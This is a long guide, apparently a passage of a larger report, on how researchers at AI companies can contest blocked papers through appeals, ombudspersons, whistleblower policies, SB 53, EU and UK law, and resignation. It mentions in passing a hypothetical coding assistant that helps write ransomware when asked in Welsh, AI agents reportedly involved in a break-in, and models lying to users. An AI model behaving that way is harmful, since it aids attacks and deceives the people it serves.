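The first people to ask are **the original reviewers**, who can usually withdraw their own objections. They already know the paper, and approving a revised draft doesn't require them to admit a mistake. The authors can send the revised draft with a short list of the objections, saying for each one what they changed or why they disagree. The risk is that they concede one sentence after another until the finding is gone. It helps if the authors agree among themselves beforehand which result they won't remove.

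Reviewers can also make a paper miss its deadline without meaning to. If a conference deadline is on Friday and a reviewer asks on Wednesday for another month of experiments, the paper will miss that conference whatever the reviewer decides. Authors can ask permission to submit on time and withdraw the paper if the final decision goes against them. This won't work if the company objects to anyone outside seeing the content.

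**A research director** can often overrule a quality objection from within the same department, but may have no authority over lawyers or product teams. The director knows the work and usually wants the group to publish. Chatterjee's director was supportive, according to an email from Yazdanbakhsh, but the director's boss had set up the committee that made the decision. Directors also influence pay and promotion, so a dispute with one over a paper can hurt the researcher later.

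**A review or resolution committee** comes closest to a real appeal if it must respond and can release the paper. It can bring in specialists and hear the authors in person, and several people may find it easier than one to reverse a colleague. But a committee is worth little if its members answer to the person whose decision or research is in dispute. A second refusal from such a committee may leave the authors worse off, because the company can then say it has considered the paper twice.

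Before agreeing to a committee, authors should ask who will sit on it, who those members report to, and when it will decide. The complaint mentions no deadline for Google's committee. If the company won't change the members, the authors can propose that both sides choose one outside specialist to check the main experiment. The reconciliation study at Google suggests that this can work even between hostile teams.

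**The chief scientist** has the expertise to judge a dispute about quality and enough rank for department heads to listen, so is a good person to ask about a paper that a product team dislikes but other scientists respect. However, a chief scientist doesn't always control publication, as LeCun's dispute with Meta showed. In both Google disputes, the most senior research executive was Dean, who had helped make the decision about Gebru's paper and had co-written the paper that Chatterjee's group criticised. Authors facing a similar conflict of interest should ask for someone else to review the decision.

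**The chief executive** can overrule nearly everyone, including the lawyers. But chief executives have little time for individual papers and no duty to consider them, and they will probably ask the executive the authors bypassed. Writing to the chief executive makes most sense when the bypassed executive has a personal stake in the outcome. The message should fit on a page and ask for something easy to grant, such as a different decision-maker. Chatterjee's first email to Pichai asked for Dean to step back, but it also accused Dean of poor judgement and complained about the *Nature* paper, the approval process and a separate blocked result.

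**The board** oversees the chief executive and can tell management to reconsider a decision. A single director normally can't release a paper, and boards rarely deal with questions this small. A board's safety committee has a clearer reason to get involved if blocking the paper would hide a danger, but then the authors are in effect making a safety report. Going to the board also shows the executives that the authors no longer trust them. One question in the lawsuit is whether Google fired Chatterjee for planning to go to the board.

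For most papers, it isn't worth going beyond the committee. By the time a chief executive replies, the authors could often have revised the paper for another conference, or someone elsewhere may have published the result.

### When the dispute becomes about conduct

Google's two well-known disputes each started over a paper and became an argument about its author's behavior. When that happens, the company can investigate the author without deciding whether the paper is sound. The investigators may not be qualified to judge that. Chatterjee argues that Employee Relations had no training to assess research on chip design.

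Authors can make this less likely by describing the problem without guessing at motives. A committee can check a claim like "The commercial tool failed on a third of the runs, and the paper counts those as wins for our method" in a day. If the claim is "The authors rigged the comparison," the committee has to decide whether colleagues are dishonest, and those colleagues have good reason to complain.

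This advice could weaken an author's legal protection. The law protects employees who report suspected law-breaking, and an author who only ever discusses baselines and default settings may find it harder to show later that they did so. A company could then argue, as Google did, that the case was merely a scientific disagreement. An author who suspects fraud should see a lawyer and report it separately, keeping the request to publish focused on the paper.

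### What an ombudsperson can do

Some organisations have an ombudsperson, whom staff can talk to without starting a formal complaint. The International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) lists independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality as the role's basic principles. The association also wants the office to report to the top of the organisation, so that no department can pressure it.

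With the author's permission, an ombudsperson could call a reviewer who has stopped answering emails, or arrange a meeting between the author and a company lawyer. The code of ethics of the International Ombudsman Association, as it was formerly called, also requires members to promote fair procedures. An ombudsperson who hears from five researchers that reviews keep missing conference deadlines could raise the problem with executives without naming anyone.

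An ombudsperson can't order the company to release a paper and won't argue the author's side. An older version of the International Ombudsman Association's standards lets the ombudsperson decide whether to act on a concern. Oregon State University's *Standards of Practice and Code of Ethics* limits the university's ombudsperson to resolving disputes informally.

The ombudsperson is a fairly safe person to talk to first because the conversation is confidential. But ombudspersons keep no permanent records of what people tell them, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Standards of Practice*, so an author who has spoken only to the ombudsperson may have no proof that they challenged the decision. They should still object in writing to whoever made it. The main exception to confidentiality is an imminent threat of serious harm, so someone whose blocked paper describes a dangerous flaw should ask how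 the office applies that exception before going into detail.

These standards are a professional body's rules, and an employer can appoint an ombuds who doesn't follow them. According to the International Ombuds Association, the American Bar Association urged US states in February 2026 to adopt a model law on ombuds offices. The model law will have no force until a state passes it.

It is unclear whether any leading AI lab has an ombudsperson who handles disputes about papers. Chatterjee's complaint describes almost two years of meetings, emails and inquiries at Google without mentioning one. Researchers can check their company's internal directory and ask whether any ombuds office listed there handles disagreements over research as well as complaints about managers.

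### What the 2026 employee campaigns won

Researchers have also tried to change company decisions by acting together. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that a shortage of top AI scientists has given some of them great influence over their employers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI towards supporting regulation, and the company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. More than 1,000 people signed a petition about "pacing the frontier", and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed such letters.

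Curi does not report that researchers gained any new say over which papers the companies release. The DeepMind petition won some relief from the non-disparagement clause, but that clause covers criticism of the company, so relaxing it gives nobody a right to publish research. A lab could have given researchers a role in publication review without announcing it, though the organizers of a public campaign that won such a role would have had good reason to announce it.

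In some ways these researchers can post on social media more freely than they can publish papers. Curi describes largely permissive policies that let them boast about results and criticise rivals on X. But OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, so the freedom to argue in public doesn't cover everything a researcher knows.

The same pressure could in principle get a blocked paper released. A company that pays a researcher hundreds of millions of dollars will be reluctant to lose them over a conference submission. A junior researcher doesn't have that leverage, and might do best to find a well-known colleague who has read the paper and will ask in writing why the company won't release it.

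## Using whistleblower and safety-reporting channels

Several AI companies have a hotline or compliance team that takes reports of wrongdoing, and an author whose managers refuse to change their decision may consider using it. These channels can offer what the chip researchers' committee at Google lacked, such as time limits and some legal protection against retaliation. But the people who run them look for broken rules or danger to people, and don't decide whether a paper is fit to publish.

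Suppose a paper shows that a company's coding assistant will help write ransomware if the user asks in Welsh, and the company blocks it. One author reports the flaw through the hotline. Investigators confirm it, engineers fix it, and the compliance team closes the case. The channel has worked as intended, but the company is still blocking the paper. The author now has a slightly stronger case for publication, because a fixed flaw is a weak reason to block the paper as hazardous, but someone still has to persuade the reviewers to reconsider.

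### When a blocked paper is also a report of wrongdoing

Reporting is simplest when a paper's findings are themselves evidence of a violation or a danger. The author can report the findings whether or not the company releases the paper, and shouldn't wait for an appeal to end if people could get hurt in the meantime.

Blocking a paper can also help a company hide a false statement. Companies can generally keep their research private, but they aren't entitled to lie about the findings. If a company tells a regulator that its model can't help with a certain kind of attack while holding back a paper showing that it can, the author can report the false statement and offer the results as evidence.

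Blocking a paper can also be a form of retaliation. For example, a researcher might report a safety problem in March and find that reviewers refuse everything they submit from April on. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines retaliation as any adverse action taken because someone used the policy, which seems broad enough to include refusing a paper. Retaliation would be hard to prove at a company that never puts its reasons for blocking papers in writing.

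An ordinary disagreement over a paper doesn't qualify for whistleblower or safety-reporting channels. OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Managers will think most decisions to block a paper meet that standard.

Anonymity is also likely to protect authors less than it protects other whistleblowers. If four people wrote a paper and a hotline report describes its main finding, the company has a short list of suspects. A report under the author's own name, however, proves that the company knew who had complained, which an employee who sues for retaliation will usually need to show.

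### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's policy, dated January 12, 2026, covers employees, interns and contractors. It separates misconduct from AI safety concerns, and only misconduct reports lead to an investigation with time limits.

OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that the company says it introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews the people involved, and works out whether anyone broke a rule. The investigator settles the outcome with the appropriate manager. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the person who made the report gets an update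 within 30 days. For some complaints, including retaliation and discrimination, the company may also check on that person 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

An author could use this track if a manager ordered them to falsify a result or blocked their paper because of their race. The investigator could confirm either complaint without judging the research. OpenAI might then discipline the manager but leave the paper blocked.

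The AI safety track covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include biased or misleading outputs that could cause harm, gaps in pre-launch testing, and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling severe risks. A paper showing that the assistant gives worse medical advice in Spanish would easily fit.

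The review is narrower than that list suggests. Compliance staff and subject experts check whether the right people made the decision, or are making it, with enough information. They may conclude that it was a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people took part. Otherwise they can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on safeguards), or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says the review isn't a formal investigation. The misconduct time limits don't apply, but Compliance tells the employee when the review is over.

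For the medical paper, the reviewers would ask whether the people in charge of the product had seen the results. If they had, and had decided to accept the gap for now, the review could end there. The review could still help patients, because a manager who has to account for a decision may fix the problem, but it would not help outside researchers or doctors whose patients use the assistant.

A deliberate breach of a safety policy counts as both misconduct and a safety concern. An author with evidence that the breach was deliberate should say so, because the misconduct track has an investigator and deadlines.

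OpenAI also says that employees may go to outside authorities, including Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the California attorney general, at any time without telling the company first. Its confidentiality agreements still forbid revealing trade secrets, and it lists taking company documents outside its computer systems as an example of misconduct, except where the law protects these acts. An author who emails a blocked draft to a private account could therefore be investigated.

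### The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026

A researcher's contact with an outside evaluator can become part of a dispute over dismissal. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. He said that talking to METR was his job.

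*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives more of the researchers' side. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch runs the whistleblower group AIWI and is not a neutral observer. OpenAI has given few details, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Neither side has said a blocked paper was involved.

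The outside authorities in OpenAI's policy are government bodies, and METR isn't one. A researcher who passes blocked findings to an evaluator may have to rely on their job description for protection. Anyone whose work includes talking to evaluators should get written confirmation of what they may share, preferably before they have sensitive findings.

### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic's channel covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and separate internal policies cover other misconduct. According to a March 2026 entry in the scaling policy's update log (Anthropic, 2023), the company released a new version of the reporting policy to staff in February. The new version added reporting channels and a way to inquire informally about possible breaches.

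The informal route suits researchers because someone with an awkward result often can't tell whether the company has broken a commitment or whether another team ran the missing test. They can ask before accusing anyone, and may get an answer that improves the paper.

Formal reports can be anonymous. According to AIWI's description of the version published in December 2025, reports went through NAVEX, a commercial hotline service, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, who was also Anthropic's chief science officer. An author might therefore be reporting to someone who helps run the research organisation that stopped the paper. If the officer took part in blocking the paper, the author should say so at the start and ask for the report to go to Anthropic's president instead.

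What counts as a breach changes when Anthropic rewrites the framework. The company replaced it with a new version in February 2026 and had revised that version three times by the end of May. Once Anthropic removes a commitment, failing to keep it is no longer noncompliance, even if a paper on the subject is alarming. Authors need to check which version applied on the day of the event they are reporting.

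Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page also lists an emergency system for incidents of harmful use and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. A researcher could post the medical results in the forum, and colleagues might act on them, but the forum is poorly suited to contesting a refusal.

### How AIWI rates the policies

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published. AIWI found that the revision wholly or partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations it had made after reviewing the earlier three-page version. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before AIWI sent its comments.

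AIWI also found that OpenAI describes no way to appeal the outcome of a report and no direct route to the board's safety committee. Even if OpenAI added an appeal, it would cover only the report, so an author could win it, get a proper investigation of the danger, and still be unable to publish the paper.

The group questions how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and executives, and whether an employee could enforce the company's promise not to retaliate. Most US tech workers are employed "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. If an author's protection comes only from company policy, a court may not enforce it.

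AIWI warns that internal reporting can be dangerous, citing research in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people raise a problem at work before going anywhere else, so most retaliation cases would begin there even if internal reporting were no riskier than external reporting. The figure therefore doesn't show how likely retaliation is. It is a good reason to see a lawyer before reporting internally, but a weaker reason to skip internal reporting altogether.

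In late January 2026, AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies* listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as disclosing that they have whistleblowing policies but not publishing them. An author can't learn from that disclosure what the policy covers. The page also cites a study of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that put Google in the bottom three.

Some employees are nervous about looking up the policies at work. One insider told AIWI that asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. A former insider said that managers would automatically find out if someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. These few anonymous comments were collected by a campaign group and may not be typical. If a company publishes its policy on a public website, employees can read it without having to ask.

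### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, gives some authors a stronger basis for raising concerns than a company policy does. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about following it, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

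The California law that Chatterjee invoked against Google protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a superior. Before SB 53, an AI company that ignored its own safety framework might not have broken any law. SB 53 made this illegal for large enough companies, so a researcher who reports it is now protected even if nobody was in danger.

SB 53 also protects reports of danger where no one has broken a law, but only if they come from "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that this definition might include most people who work on safety or security, or only a small team. Courts may have to decide. The law probably doesn't protect contractors at all, although labs often use them for safety testing.

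The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The AI must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A paper showing that a chatbot gives diabetics the wrong insulin dose wouldn't meet this test, even if the errors killed hundreds of people in separate incidents. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers serious danger to a single person, according to LawAI.

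A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to look into the problem. The company can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent this. LawAI points out that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, so OpenAI's own policy could be broader than the statute on this point.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The version of the law published by FindLaw requires the company to give the person who made the report monthly updates, and to share reports and responses at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused. AIWI found neither commitment in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI may do both in practice, and a covered employee there can cite the law to ask for the monthly updates.

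If the company retaliates, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can intervene before the case is over, and must consider whether the punishment would discourage other employees from speaking up. The employee can also sue for damages, which may worry a large company more than the state's maximum fine of $10,000 for each retaliation violation.

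Reporting through these channels doesn't get a paper published. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 doesn't let anyone order the release of research. It also exempts employees' reports from public records requests. Officials can share the reports with lawmakers or other agencies, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish an annual summary with identifying details removed, but other scientists might never see the finding. LawAI adds that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect employees who go public, even when the danger is imminent.

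*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. These might not include California's whistleblower protections, so a researcher in either state should check that state's rules.

### European and British law

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in a long list of fields. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days, and respond on the substance within three months. From August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, extends this protection to reports of violations of that act. The act requires companies offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious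 incidents. A blocked paper could be evidence that a company failed to do so.

The directive also protects some public disclosures. According to OpenAI's appendix for EU staff, a person may be protected if they have already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time, if the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if they reasonably expect that an authority would expose them to retaliation or that someone would destroy the evidence.

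The directive comes closer to permitting publication than anything in SB 53, but it doesn't extend to a whole paper. It protects only what someone reasonably believes they need to disclose to reveal a breach. An author might be able to post a table showing that the company never ran a required safety test, but would have trouble justifying the rest of the paper.

UK law matters most to Google DeepMind's staff in London. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths, and the danger need only be likely. Workers can tell their employer, a lawyer or an official on a government list, which includes members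 of Parliament. The Act also protects disclosures to the press under stricter conditions, and a contract can't waive these rights.

A breach of another country's law can also count. If Google failed to follow the safety framework that SB 53 requires, a DeepMind researcher in London could in principle rely on that breach of California law in a British employment tribunal, though nobody seems to have tried this.

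### The bills in Congress

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, shows no progress since the bill was referred to a Senate committee that month. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version was law when the article appeared in August. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, so a researcher should check the final text before relying on these protections.

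The Grassley bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Government employees have had similar protection for decades, and courts haven't required the danger to be catastrophic. The paper on insulin doses would be much more likely to qualify under this standard than under SB 53. The amendment would also cover contractors.

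Another bill would help authors whose papers contradict a company's advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices, but it has no comprehensive programme to protect people who report them. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a proposal from October that would protect current and former employees from retaliation and give them incentives to come forward.

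### Three blocked papers at one company

A hypothetical AI company in San Francisco, large enough for all of SB 53 to apply, has blocked three papers. Each lead author is wondering whether to call the hotline.

The first paper compares safety tests across several models. In its published framework, the company promises that outside experts will test whether each model can help with biological weapons before the model is released, and it reported that they did this for the newest model. The dates in the paper's appendix show that the experts began testing nine days after launch. The reviewers have refused the paper, calling the dates confidential.

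This author has a strong case for reporting, because the company appears to have broken its own framework and made a false public statement. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe this can tell the attorney general, without having to show that the late test put anyone at risk. Under a policy like OpenAI's, the matter would count as a safety concern, or as misconduct if someone knew the dates and published the statement anyway. Under Anthropic's policy, the author could begin with an informal inquiry, in case the appendix left out an earlier round of tests.

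The report should quote the promise, the public statement and the dates, and mention the blocked paper only as the source of the dates. If it opens with two pages about unfair reviewers, investigators may file it as a grievance. A federal trade secret law lets the author show confidential material in confidence to a lawyer or government official, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The author should not offer to drop the report in exchange for publication, because the offer could look like blackmail.

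If the attorney general acts, the company might pay a penalty and correct its report, but it could still refuse the paper. Once the real dates are public, however, the company can no longer say they are confidential, and the author can go back to publication review with that argument.

The second paper, by an economist, finds that accounting firms that bought the company's assistant hired 12 percent fewer trainees over the next year. The communications department has refused it because the company's spring campaign is about AI creating jobs.

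This finding probably doesn't belong in a whistleblower channel, however important it is. The firms broke no law by hiring fewer people, and neither did the company by selling them software. Lost traineeships aren't a catastrophic risk under SB 53 or a breach of a safety framework. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern includes harm to society, so a similar channel might accept the report. But Compliance would probably conclude that the executives had read the paper and made a business decision, so an appeal would suit this author better.

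The answer changes if the company has made specific claims that the paper contradicts. If it told investors that its own research had found no effect on hiring, the economist would have evidence of a possibly misleading statement, which is a matter for the SEC. Reporting it only inside the company would be risky because, as AIWI notes, the Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law protecting people who report to the SEC, doesn't cover employees who have complained only to their employer. If the company had made the claim to customers, the economist would more naturally report it to the FTC, and the October bill would make doing so safer. A slogan about creating jobs is probably too vague to report to either agency.

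The third paper describes a way to train models with a third less computing power. The company is withholding the paper indefinitely so competitors can't use the method.

No whistleblower channel will help when a lab blocks a paper only to protect a trade secret and nobody is in danger. Keeping a trade secret is legal, so sending the method to an agency wouldn't count as reporting a violation. An author who sent it could lose their job and the protection that trade secret law gives whistleblowers.

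The block would be harder to accept if the method made models safer, for example by catching most cases in which a model lies to its users, because other companies' customers would go without that protection while the method stayed secret. But SB 53 covers dangers from the company's own activities, and applying it to a company that merely keeps a fix to itself would be a stretch. The author would do better to ask the research director for a release date and suggest that the company share the method privately with other labs' safety teams in the meantime.

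## Speaking out, resigning or publishing after leaving

If nobody inside the company will release a paper, its author can sign an open letter, talk to a reporter, resign and say why, or redo the research elsewhere. The public often learns from these actions that a company is holding something back, but seldom learns what the research found.

A researcher's duty to keep company secrets continues after the job ends and normally covers unpublished results, internal data and emails. It doesn't cover public facts or the general skills a scientist takes to the next job. A former employee can therefore usually say "I left because I couldn't publish on AI and jobs", but can't post the table that the company's reviewers blocked. If the contract also has a non-disparagement clause, the company could sue over the complaint alone.

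### Open letters and leaks

An open letter is usually the least risky choice, because colleagues share the risk and the text needn't contain anything secret. US labour law gives some protection to employees who act together over working conditions, but it excludes supervisors and may not cover a dispute about publication review. Including the blocked findings would turn the letter into a leak. Gebru's colleagues revealed much about Google's review process in their 2020 letter, but the paper itself could be published because some of its authors worked elsewhere.

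Leaks have done more to make the findings themselves known. When someone posted the chip researchers' rebuttal in 2022, outside specialists could read about the experiments and debate them. But a leaked draft is hard to turn into a published paper. The company normally owns the copyright, so it can ask websites to take the draft down, and the authors can't sign a journal's publishing agreement without the company's consent. They may not want to admit that the draft is theirs, since the company can fire whoever leaked it and sue for breach of contract.

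An author who talks to a reporter without sharing the draft takes a smaller legal risk, but readers then learn only about the dispute and can't judge the research.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred people from mentioning that it existed, so when a former employee didn't criticise OpenAI, outsiders couldn't tell whether the agreement was the reason.

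Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement and shared the details with Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox. The New York Times reported that he was prepared to lose equity worth about $1.7 million. After Piper's story, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

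In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Besides the protection from retaliation mentioned earlier, the signatories asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected.

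A company that did what the letter asks would have to tolerate a researcher saying in public that its assistant gives worse medical advice in Spanish. The letter also lists worsening inequality among AI's risks, so a finding about lost jobs might be covered too. But if the company had blocked a paper on commercial grounds, the trade secret exception would probably apply. The letter was only a request, so a researcher can't enforce it.

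### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned on October 20, 2026, because of Google's military contracts. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she had stopped working in April, using sick leave and holiday, the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon. Her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke to the BBC anyway. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but "being sued by Google is different".

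IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that her resignation and another researcher's led UK colleagues to check their own contracts. *The Washington Post*, which broke the news of their petition on November 3, had seen one contract and interviewed two employees. According to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), the employees described an internal discussion that dozens of people joined, some of whom compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*.

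New contracts no longer restrict what people say after they leave, and an executive has told UK staff that Google won't enforce the restriction in existing contracts against people who leave. Neither step helps employees who stay, including authors who want to complain about a blocked paper.

Google's promise is also weaker than OpenAI's release, because the clause is still in the contract. English courts can hold a company to a clear promise not to enforce a contractual right if someone has relied on that promise, but the company may be able to withdraw it for the future by giving notice. Anyone planning to rely on Google's promise would be safer getting it in writing first.

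It is also unclear whether a research finding counts as criticism. Liguori told the BBC that she didn't consider talking about facts to be criticism, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the interview. A court might agree with her, but some non-disparagement clauses cover any statement that could harm a company's reputation, even a true one. Under such a clause, a former Google employee could breach the contract by publishing test scores that show Gemini models doing worse than competitors.

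None of the published accounts says that Liguori or the protesters had a blocked paper.

### Brundage and Turner explain why they left

Miles Brundage gave the clearest public account of publication limits at OpenAI when he left in October 2024. He had worked there for more than six years, starting as a research scientist and ending as an adviser to executives and the board on preparing for more powerful AI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that the company had become so prominent, and staff reviewed its output "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about.

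Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, and he thought it reasonable for a company to limit what its researchers publish. But he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also left because he wanted to be less biased and thought he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. He didn't say which reason mattered most.

Brundage's post shows that OpenAI's limits on publishing helped drive away someone who had helped write the company's policies, but he doesn't describe a blocked paper or say which subjects caused trouble or who objected. He may have wanted to stay on good terms with OpenAI, since he still hoped to publish a joint paper with it. He also expected to lose some access to information about the newest systems, which is a real disadvantage for someone who forecasts AI progress.

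Alex Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind in 2026 over its Pentagon contract. His account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, shows how hard it is to explain a resignation while keeping confidences. He doesn't quote anyone's private words without permission. He warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations, and says he left out material that would have supported his arguments. A researcher who wants to explain why a blocked paper should have been published faces the same problem, because the best evidence that the company was wrong is usually the paper itself.

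### Cunningham and OpenAI's economic research

When Brundage left, OpenAI broke up his team. The team's economists, who had recently moved out of it, went to work under Aaron Chatterji, the company's first chief economist. OpenAI (2024) announced that Chatterji would lead research to understand AI's economic effects and spread its benefits widely.

Tom Cunningham, one of those economists, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. WIRED made the message public that December, when it reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing research showing AI could harm the economy. WIRED's four sources said at least two members of the team had quit in frustration.

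Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. This gave people some reason to worry, because the team answered to an executive who was responsible for the company's public standing and so had a stake in any paper about layoffs.

Soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on "hard subjects". Kwon wrote that he wasn't against talking about such subjects, as quoted in Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. But he argued that OpenAI puts AI into the world as well as studying it, so people expect it to take responsibility for the results. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had expanded its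 economic research since hiring Chatterji.

Kwon has a point about responsibility, but papers shouldn't have to offer a solution to each problem they identify. An economist who shows that companies hire fewer trainees after buying an AI assistant may have no idea what to do about it, and improving the paper wouldn't change that. Google had raised a similar objection to Gebru's paper five years earlier, saying that it highlighted risks without ways to reduce them.

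*The New York Times*, relying on anonymous sources, reported in spring 2026 that Lehane had stopped or sidelined five studies. *AI Politics 13*, Saunders's commentary on that report, lists their subjects as AI's environmental impact, the gender gap among ChatGPT users, differences between urban and rural use, ChatGPT's influence on career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane said on the record that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics", which is a defence of choosing some studies over others.

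Some of those studies may never have become papers. Dropping an unpromising project is ordinary management, but it looks more like blocking if the company loses interest after a researcher has the results. Outsiders can't tell which happened here, and nobody has published findings from any of the five studies.

### What companies can fairly keep secret

Companies have good reasons to keep some research confidential beyond the commercial and hazard grounds already described. Reviewers will be more candid if they don't expect their comments to become public. And if any author could overrule the company by resigning and posting the paper, the company would have to keep sensitive data from its researchers, which would make their work worse.

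That case does little to justify non-disparagement clauses, because confidentiality clauses already protect secrets and a former employee can criticise a company without revealing any. Some former employees do bear grudges, and outsiders can't check what some of them say, so a company might cite both problems in defence of the clauses. But former employees who own shares have a reason to praise the company, and nobody asks them to sign a promise not to praise it.

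The researchers' argument is strongest when the company is the only source of the facts. One DeepMind employee told *The Washington Post* that speaking out is "often" the only way people learn about harms and potential harms. Outsiders can measure whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice by using it, but they can't count how many of its users followed the advice.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club. An employee with a non-disparagement clause would reasonably want to know whether that includes talking to people outside Google.

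### Redoing the work somewhere else

A researcher who wants to publish a blocked idea after leaving a lab is safest starting again from public material. The researcher takes no drafts, code or data from the lab and keeps a dated record of the public sources used for each step, which helps if the lab later claims that the new paper contains its secrets.

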